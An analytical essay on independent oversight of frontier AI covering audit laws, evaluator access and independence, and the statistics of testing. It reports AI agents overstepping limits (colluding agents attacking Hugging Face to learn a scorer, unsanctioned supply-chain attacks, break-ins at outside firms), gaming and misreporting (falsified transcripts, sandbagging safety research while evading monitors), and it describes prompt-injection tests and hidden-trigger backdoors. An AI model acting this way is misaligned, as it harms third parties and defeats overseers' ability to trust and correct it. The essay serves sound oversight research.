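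People outside these groups also see the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework and finds that most of what it needs to work doesn't exist yet, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out the assessments.

Writing a poor method into law can do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company can point to a clean audit even when the auditor had no chance of finding the problem. Legislators who wrote today's interpretability techniques into a statute might produce the same result.

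*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves time to train auditors and agree on methods. It adds that the law will create demand for both. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the auditors would have to understand, endorsed the bill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have enough funding and access.

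Since methods won't mature without access, a legislature could give evaluators a right to perform certain operations and leave the choice of tests to guidance that officials can revise. That wouldn't produce more evaluators by 2028. A state with too few evaluators could start with the largest developers and add the others later.

### Smaller firms and the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November 2026 plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that a large laboratory with one family of models can spread the fixed costs of compliance over enormous revenue, while a business with many small custom models can't.

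Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000. That is 12% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $5 million, and 0.12% for one that earns $500 million. Even a $5 million audit would cost the larger company only 1%. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Illinois audit duty covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Bos's warning about start-ups is therefore a weak objection to the audit duty in the final law.

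The case for keeping deep access rare is stronger against a threshold based only on computing power. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objects to a proposed line of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what developers use to train the leading models. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary companies would cross it.

Amodei had answered the same charge in August. In a post that Kahn quotes, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models. In a passage that the newsletter The Code reproduces, he added that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.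 Kahn replies to Sacks that food safety rules are easier for restaurant chains to follow than for family businesses, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Neither answer shows that a particular bill is harmless to competition, because that depends on the bill's thresholds and exemptions. Proof of Anthropic's self-interest wouldn't show that inspection is a bad idea either. Karpf also thinks Amodei's interests conflict with his moral concerns, and concludes that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself.

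VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and alter. Deep access to downloadable models costs the developer almost nothing because the weights are already public. The fixed costs that worry Sacks would come mainly from paperwork and company audits.

### What would change each side's mind

In an October post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft federal bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". His response to a bill that combined a threshold that rose with the frontier and a revenue floor like the one in Illinois would show whether he meant it.

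Before Illinois required audits, CCIA wanted it to settle whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need licences. Virginia's study should help answer these questions, and the first Illinois audits will provide practical evidence. If several auditors examined similar developers and reached conclusions that other experts could reproduce, the argument that AI auditing is too immature to require would lose most of its force. The argument would be much stronger if the auditors' conclusions varied widely, or if every company passed and serious faults emerged soon afterwards.

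Supporters of compulsory access should watch how developers respond when a voluntary evaluator finds something that could hurt the developer's business. The case for compulsion would be weaker if a developer delayed an important launch because of the finding, let the evaluator publish it, and offered at least as much access the next time. But a few such cases at Anthropic or OpenAI would still be little evidence about a developer that had never let an evaluator in.

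## The case for opening the company as well as the model

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access let overseers inspect a model in increasing technical depth, but some important questions about risk can't be answered by inspecting the model. Two examples from Apollo Research are whether a company's monitors cover every place where it runs a model, and how the company responds when a model behaves in a worrying way. Even an overseer with the full weights would need company information to answer these, such as monitoring records, incident logs, internal test results and what staff remember.

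People who hold this view care about the terms evaluators work under as well as the evidence. GovAI lists seven matters to settle when evaluators work inside a company: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It would start with three subjects, of which only the last is mainly about a model: how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well aligned the models are.

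METR did work of this kind at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, on different terms each time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

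Most of these details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. During their six days at OpenAI, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

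The investigators' evidence got much better over the course of their visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, so they could learn little about agents that knew of the attack but stayed out of it. They noted the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the final visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Other overseers could also measure how selective one set of records is by comparing it with another, but this check would fail if a company had trimmed both sets in the same way.

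The scope was much narrower than the evidence. Wijk and colleagues agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which added one of them and chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. Yet OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation therefore gives a detailed account of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but it can't explain where the tendency came from, which would have required assessing the training run.

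The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't rerun it with one circumstance changed. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, for much of the reading. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have misled them without their noticing.

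### What Anthropic's private evidence changed

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has let METR read a fuller private version. Among other claims about misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer didn't intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. The second claim depends on the company's monitoring and security as much as on the models.

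Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

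Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the same verdict for the wrong reason. The reason matters for the next model, because good monitoring might still work on a more capable one, but a verdict based on limited capability no longer holds once a model has the missing capability.

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn went further, because it dealt with how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a question that no inspection of a single model could answer. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR examined internal benchmark results for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It didn't have unrestricted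 access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny lists alternatives that show the estimate is loose.

| Way of estimating | Speed relative to the earlier period |
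|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

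The private documents also gave a more precise picture of Anthropic's own estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it made a close call sound settled. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

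The public has had to take much of this on trust. METR explains in a note at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read what the public can't, which is one advantage of a legal power such as the European Commission's right to request information.

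### Turning access into evidence

In September 2026, after the leading companies had promised to let evaluators in, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considered how to make the results useful. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that an evaluator can spend weeks in a company's offices and learn nothing that would change anyone's mind if the company chose the question or the records could only have supported one answer.

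A review of an earlier Anthropic report shows the difference. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) had access to non-public material and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, so the survey had flaws that more access to it would not have fixed.

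Apollo Research proposes that developers state what they believe about their models' safety, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each claim. Its list of claims about scheming includes that strong tests find no propensity in the model to subvert its developers, and that the company would detect subversive reasoning. An evaluator can test the second claim, for instance, by planting suspicious reasoning in a set of transcripts and counting how much of it the monitors catch. However, a developer might make only claims it expects to survive testing, so overseers would need the power to add their own.

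Even a well-run assessment can examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Opening the company particularly risks the last of these, because a company can easily pass an audit of its procedures on paper. An auditor might confirm that staff followed every step before a release even though none of the steps covered agents in internal tests.

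### Who sets the scope and who can publish

The terms of the four assessments below differ in ways that a ranking by technical depth would not show. Mowshowitz reproduces the terms of the last one, Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI.

| Assessment | Main evidence | Scope | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Seven agreed questions, within dates OpenAI chose | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
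| Misalignment review (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | One section of that report | The entire review, though Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration (November) | Internal data, surveys and interviews | The speed-up of research at Anthropic | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions |
| Embedded pilot at OpenAI (from November) | Checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Four claims about subversion | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |

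Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, which it could veto, and a great deal from the November one, which it could redact, even though a right to veto looks much worse. Readers of the November review still learned more about what they were missing, because METR could tell them.

Under an unusual rule in the OpenAI pilot, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a month. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the evaluators can't verify it from the logs, they can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits their conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that might embarrass it. Scope has loosened in at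 least one respect, because METR had a fixed list of questions in August but is now to set its own priorities within the large training run that OpenAI selected.

When the evidence is confidential, readers have to rely on the evaluator's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum says that a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings. It also wants companies to give several evaluators access and let them publish their disagreements. One of OpenAI's four assessors, the interpretability company Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

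In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that no such standard can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

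The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged this pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. But Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Better disclosure forms wouldn't remove this pressure, but a legal right of entry could if a regulator chose who used it.

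### What records leave out

Company records can be incomplete even when the company is trying to be open. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models at outside organisations, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

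This episode supports opening the company, since an outsider's request for records exposed the gap. The cause of the incidents also supports it. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet during tests that they were told were simulations, and studying the weights would not have revealed it. But an overseer who had asked for the incident log in July would have received three entries and nothing about the fourth incident. Similarly, OpenAI's incident log could not have included the Hugging Face break-in during the week when the company didn't know about it.

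Documents can't describe a tendency that the developer hasn't noticed. To find one, somebody has to examine the model or the raw transcripts of its behaviour. Models can tamper with transcripts, though, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined. Tests of the model also helped persuade METR's reviewers to accept the conclusion of Anthropic's February report. They would probably have disagreed with it if they had relied on the report alone, but their own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

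Access to the model alone can also miss problems. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test before public release would not have covered it. Even an evaluator who queried that model might have seen nothing wrong. The behaviour emerged among many agents that had impossible tasks and shared a piece of software, and a single copy with a solvable task would have had little reason to cheat. An evaluator who knows how the company runs its models knows which conditions to test them in.

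An overseer's need for each kind of access therefore depends on the claim it wants to check.

| Kind of claim | Example | Access to the model | Company information | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can't run a research project by itself | Queries to a version that doesn't refuse; fine-tuning if a little training might bring the ability out | Earlier test results, elicitation methods and examples of what staff get the model to do | The model underperforms on purpose, or the testers prompt it badly |
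| Tendency | The model doesn't work against its developers | Chains of thought, activations and several checkpoints, under realistic conditions | Transcripts from training and internal use, and the setting in which agents run | The model recognises the test, or nobody recreates the conditions that trigger the behaviour |
| Safeguard strength | Monitors would catch an agent that broke out of a test | Attacks on the safeguards as the company actually runs them | Alert logs, lists of the systems that monitors cover, and records of how staff responded | Logs omit the attacks that the monitors missed |
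| Company conduct | Staff followed the release procedure | Little, beyond confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Decision records, emails and interviews, with the evaluator choosing the sample | Records are selective, or the procedure itself overlooks the risk |

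## What can be found by querying a model

An overseer who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs can still prove that the model has a dangerous ability, measure how often it succeeds, find weaknesses in its safeguards and compare it with earlier models. Proving a danger is absent is much harder, because the overseer sees only how the model responds to the inputs tried. The results also depend on which version of the model the overseer queries and how skilfully.

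### What queries can prove

The clearest results come from tasks whose outcome a computer can check, such as breaking into a network. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

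One success proves that the model can do the task, at least on a small, undefended network. If the model's true success rate is 10%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no successes.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate in that setting is at least 78%. But a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team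 was watching, so its success rate against a real company could be much lower.

Queries can also reveal what a model does without being asked. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could reach. In 29% of runs (100 scenarios, five runs each), GPT-6 Astra tried to slip malicious code into an outside open-source project without authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though the testers used fewer scenarios for GPT-5.5. The testers think GPT-6 Astra may have behaved this way partly because it recognised the simulation, but they still find the behaviour concerning.

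Testers can measure resistance to attack similarly. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it tried 31 published methods of hijacking an AI agent through emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, it picked the best method on one set of scenarios and measured that method's success on another, since a real attacker would also look for the best method. Even a low failure rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in material it was reading. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would give an attacker about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

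### What each version of the model reveals

Overseers can query a model in several forms, each of which removes a different blind spot.

| What the overseer queries | What it makes visible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the safeguards work as customers encounter them | A warning comes after release, limits on requests keep samples small, and filters can hide what the model can do |
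| A pre-release interface | Dangers the company can still act on before release | The developer may change the model before releasing it |
| A helpful-only version | Abilities that refusals would hide | The model may fail because of poor prompts or on purpose, and the released version may behave differently |
| The model with its classifiers off | What the model attempts before a filter blocks it | The result doesn't show how safe the complete system is |
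| The raw chain of thought | Whether the model refused, misunderstood the task or lacked the ability | The model may leave out the reasoning that matters |

AISI combined three of these in its supply-chain test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It tested the model before release, with the cyber classifiers off and the chain of thought visible. The classifiers would probably have blocked much of what the testers saw. The chain of thought showed that the model sometimes attacked a target after concluding that it was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks, the model asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sometimes it did so after writing that the reply was probably automated. The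 testers could not have known from its actions alone that it suspected this.

An overseer therefore needs to test the model with the classifiers on, to measure the danger from the product as it stands, and with them off, to measure how much of its safety depends on them.

Testing without filters also carries risks. AISI gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters for certain tests. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine test in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Overseers who query a model with its safeguards off need secure facilities even if they never see its weights.

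The chain of thought is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. When told to underperform on tests without getting caught, Astra evaded the monitors. That experiment shows only that the model can hide underperformance when asked to. But *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model also quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

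### What a clean result means

The 3/n limit for deep inspections with no overturned verdicts also applies to queries with no failures. If a model misbehaves on a proportion p of inputs of some kind, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

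If a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 1,000. A model that fails that often would still pass all 3,000 trials about 5% of the time, and a model that fails once in 10,000 times would pass them all about 74% of the time. If people used the second model ten million times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

The same arithmetic applies when testers fail to find an ability. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. If those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be about 7%. The most capable models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, so the test is good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind them, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't do such tasks at all.

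The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario may not be. If 500 runs like those in the supply-chain test had all been clean, the bound would seem to be 0.6%. But if a model's behaviour depended mostly on the scenario, 500 runs across 100 scenarios would be little more informative than 100 independent trials, and the bound would be closer to 3%.

Above all, the bound covers only inputs like those in the test. A model might misbehave only when its input contains a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion such sequences, so testers guessing at random would almost certainly never find the right one. More clean trials without the trigger would lower the calculated bound, but testers still wouldn't know what the model does when the trigger appears. Testers have a better chance if the trigger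 is something they might think of, such as a mention of a particular company.

### How much depends on the testers

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on one set of hacking tests and gives them only simple supporting software. This makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and it thinks recent models would do even better with a higher limit.

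Small changes in wording can matter just as much. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that most often led GPT-6 Astra to take unsanctioned actions and added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A team that tested only the version with the added line would have thought the model much safer.

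Testers can also overstate a model's ability by adjusting their prompts until it does well on the questions they intend to report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends in *Best Practice* that testers refine their methods on 70–80% of the questions and report results from the rest. It also asks them to record whether safeguards were on. Without that record, a reader comparing two models might mistake one model's refusals for a lack of ability.

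### Whether customers get the model that was tested

A test result applies to the version that the testers queried, and developers keep changing their models. The Decoder reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. Even if the two versions were equally able, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time with so few attempts. But the later version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, so it was probably more capable, and an overseer who had tested only the early version would have underestimated it.

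*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls the period during which an audit result stays true its "temporal validity". This period can end without the auditor knowing. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the example of a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

A dishonest provider could also swap the model deliberately. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers could detect this from outside. One possible substitute is a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision and costs less to run. Classifiers they trained to distinguish its text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the two models' outputs worked better for larger models, but it failed when the provider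 used the substitute for only one answer in five. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

These experiments used models with public weights, so the researchers could compare against their own copies. An overseer of a closed model usually has no copy. Cruder swaps are easier to catch. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers' versions scored about 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 83.82% for the official one.

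Detecting that a model has changed is easier than proving which model it is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that token probabilities can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does about as well from output text alone. It uses inputs where two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely output, because a slight change in the weights can then change which token the model produces. This method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones. After testing a model, an overseer could run such a check every day and ask the developer to explain any change.

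An alarm wouldn't show whether the change was dangerous, or even whether the model itself had changed. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that tests based on one reference configuration can flag an honest provider's new settings as a model substitution. The check is also less useful if the overseer tested a helpful-only version, because that version was never meant to match the public one. To confirm that the right model is running, the overseer would need company records or hardware that can verify the weights.

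### How querying compares with looking inside

The best evidence for this tier comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which compared black-box and white-box tools on the same models. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. These combinations produced 56 models.

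The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
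| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

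Honesty steering did so badly partly because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Other white-box tools did better. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training, they averaged slightly worse than chat.

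Black-box tools could even find a behaviour with a narrow trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, with the second AI's help, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had instilled it.

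These results suggest that deeper access doesn't always help an overseer find more. They also show that success depends heavily on skill, because the same three tools made no difference until a second AI helped the investigator use them. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer these tools, so a law that gave overseers a right to "query" a model would need to specify whether they could supply the start of its answer or have it continue raw text.

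These results may overstate how well querying works. Raw text completion did best on models trained on documents, perhaps because it resembles the format of their training, and it might not reveal a real model's faults as easily. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging.

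### What would settle how far querying can go

The hardest AuditBench models would be a good test of whether overseers need access to internals, because neither kind of tool worked well on them. Researchers could repeat the experiment with much stronger investigators and steadily larger budgets, limiting one group to queries and giving another access to internals as well. If the query-only group's success rate kept rising and stayed close to the other group's, overseers could find out a lot with better investigators and more queries. If it levelled off while the other group kept improving, that would be strong evidence for giving overseers deeper access.

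The experiment should include sandbagging models and faults that nobody planted. GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research is a useful case because OpenAI knows which tasks it affected. Evaluators who don't know which tasks those are could test Astra and a model without the problem, using only queries. If they found the problem in Astra and raised no false alarm about the other model, the case for inspecting internals to catch this kind of sandbagging would be considerably weaker.

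## What reading and altering activations adds

An overseer who reads a model's activations can sometimes detect information that the model represents internally but doesn't state in its output. An overseer who can also change the activations can test whether that information affects the model's behavior. The strongest evidence that this matters comes from experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. But the tools also make mistakes, some of which are hard to check. Token probabilities reveal much less, though they can make some ordinary tests far quicker.

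### Fewer samples with token probabilities

Part of the error in any test based on sampled answers is luck. Suppose an evaluator gives a model N multiple-choice questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model has a probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly. If the evaluator samples one answer to each question, the variance of the average score is

p̄(1 − p̄) / N

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. An evaluator who sees the token probabilities can read each pᵢ directly, so the only remaining error comes from which questions happened to be drawn:

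Var(pᵢ) / N

The size of the reduction depends on how undecided the model is. In both cases below, the model averages 50%, and the evaluator wants a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Model's chance of a correct answer | Questions needed with one sample each | Questions needed with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 385 | 16 |
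| 10% on half the questions, 90% on the rest | 385 | 246 |

Token probabilities help even more with rare answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a harmful answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in four, it will produce that answer about once in a million attempts. An evaluator would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but could calculate its probability from a single query if the interface can score text that the evaluator supplies.

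That query covers only one wording, and the model might express the same idea in thousands of others. The method also works less well for a model that reasons before it answers, because the final probabilities depend on the chain of thought it wrote, so the evaluator would still have to sample many chains of thought. Token probabilities save very little for a hacking task that takes an agent hours.

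### How to train a probe

To build a probe for lying, researchers first collect examples of the model lying and telling the truth, and label each one. They run the model on every example and save the activations at a chosen layer. Then they fit a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard version, which uses logistic regression on one layer:

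P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the model unchanged.

A model with only two activations at that layer could have a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For activations of (1.5, 0.5), the sum inside the formula is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives an 88% probability of a lie. For (0.2, 0.9), the sum is −1 and the probability is 27%. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same. Researchers then test the probe on examples held back from training, preferably from different sources, and choose the probability at which it raises an alarm.

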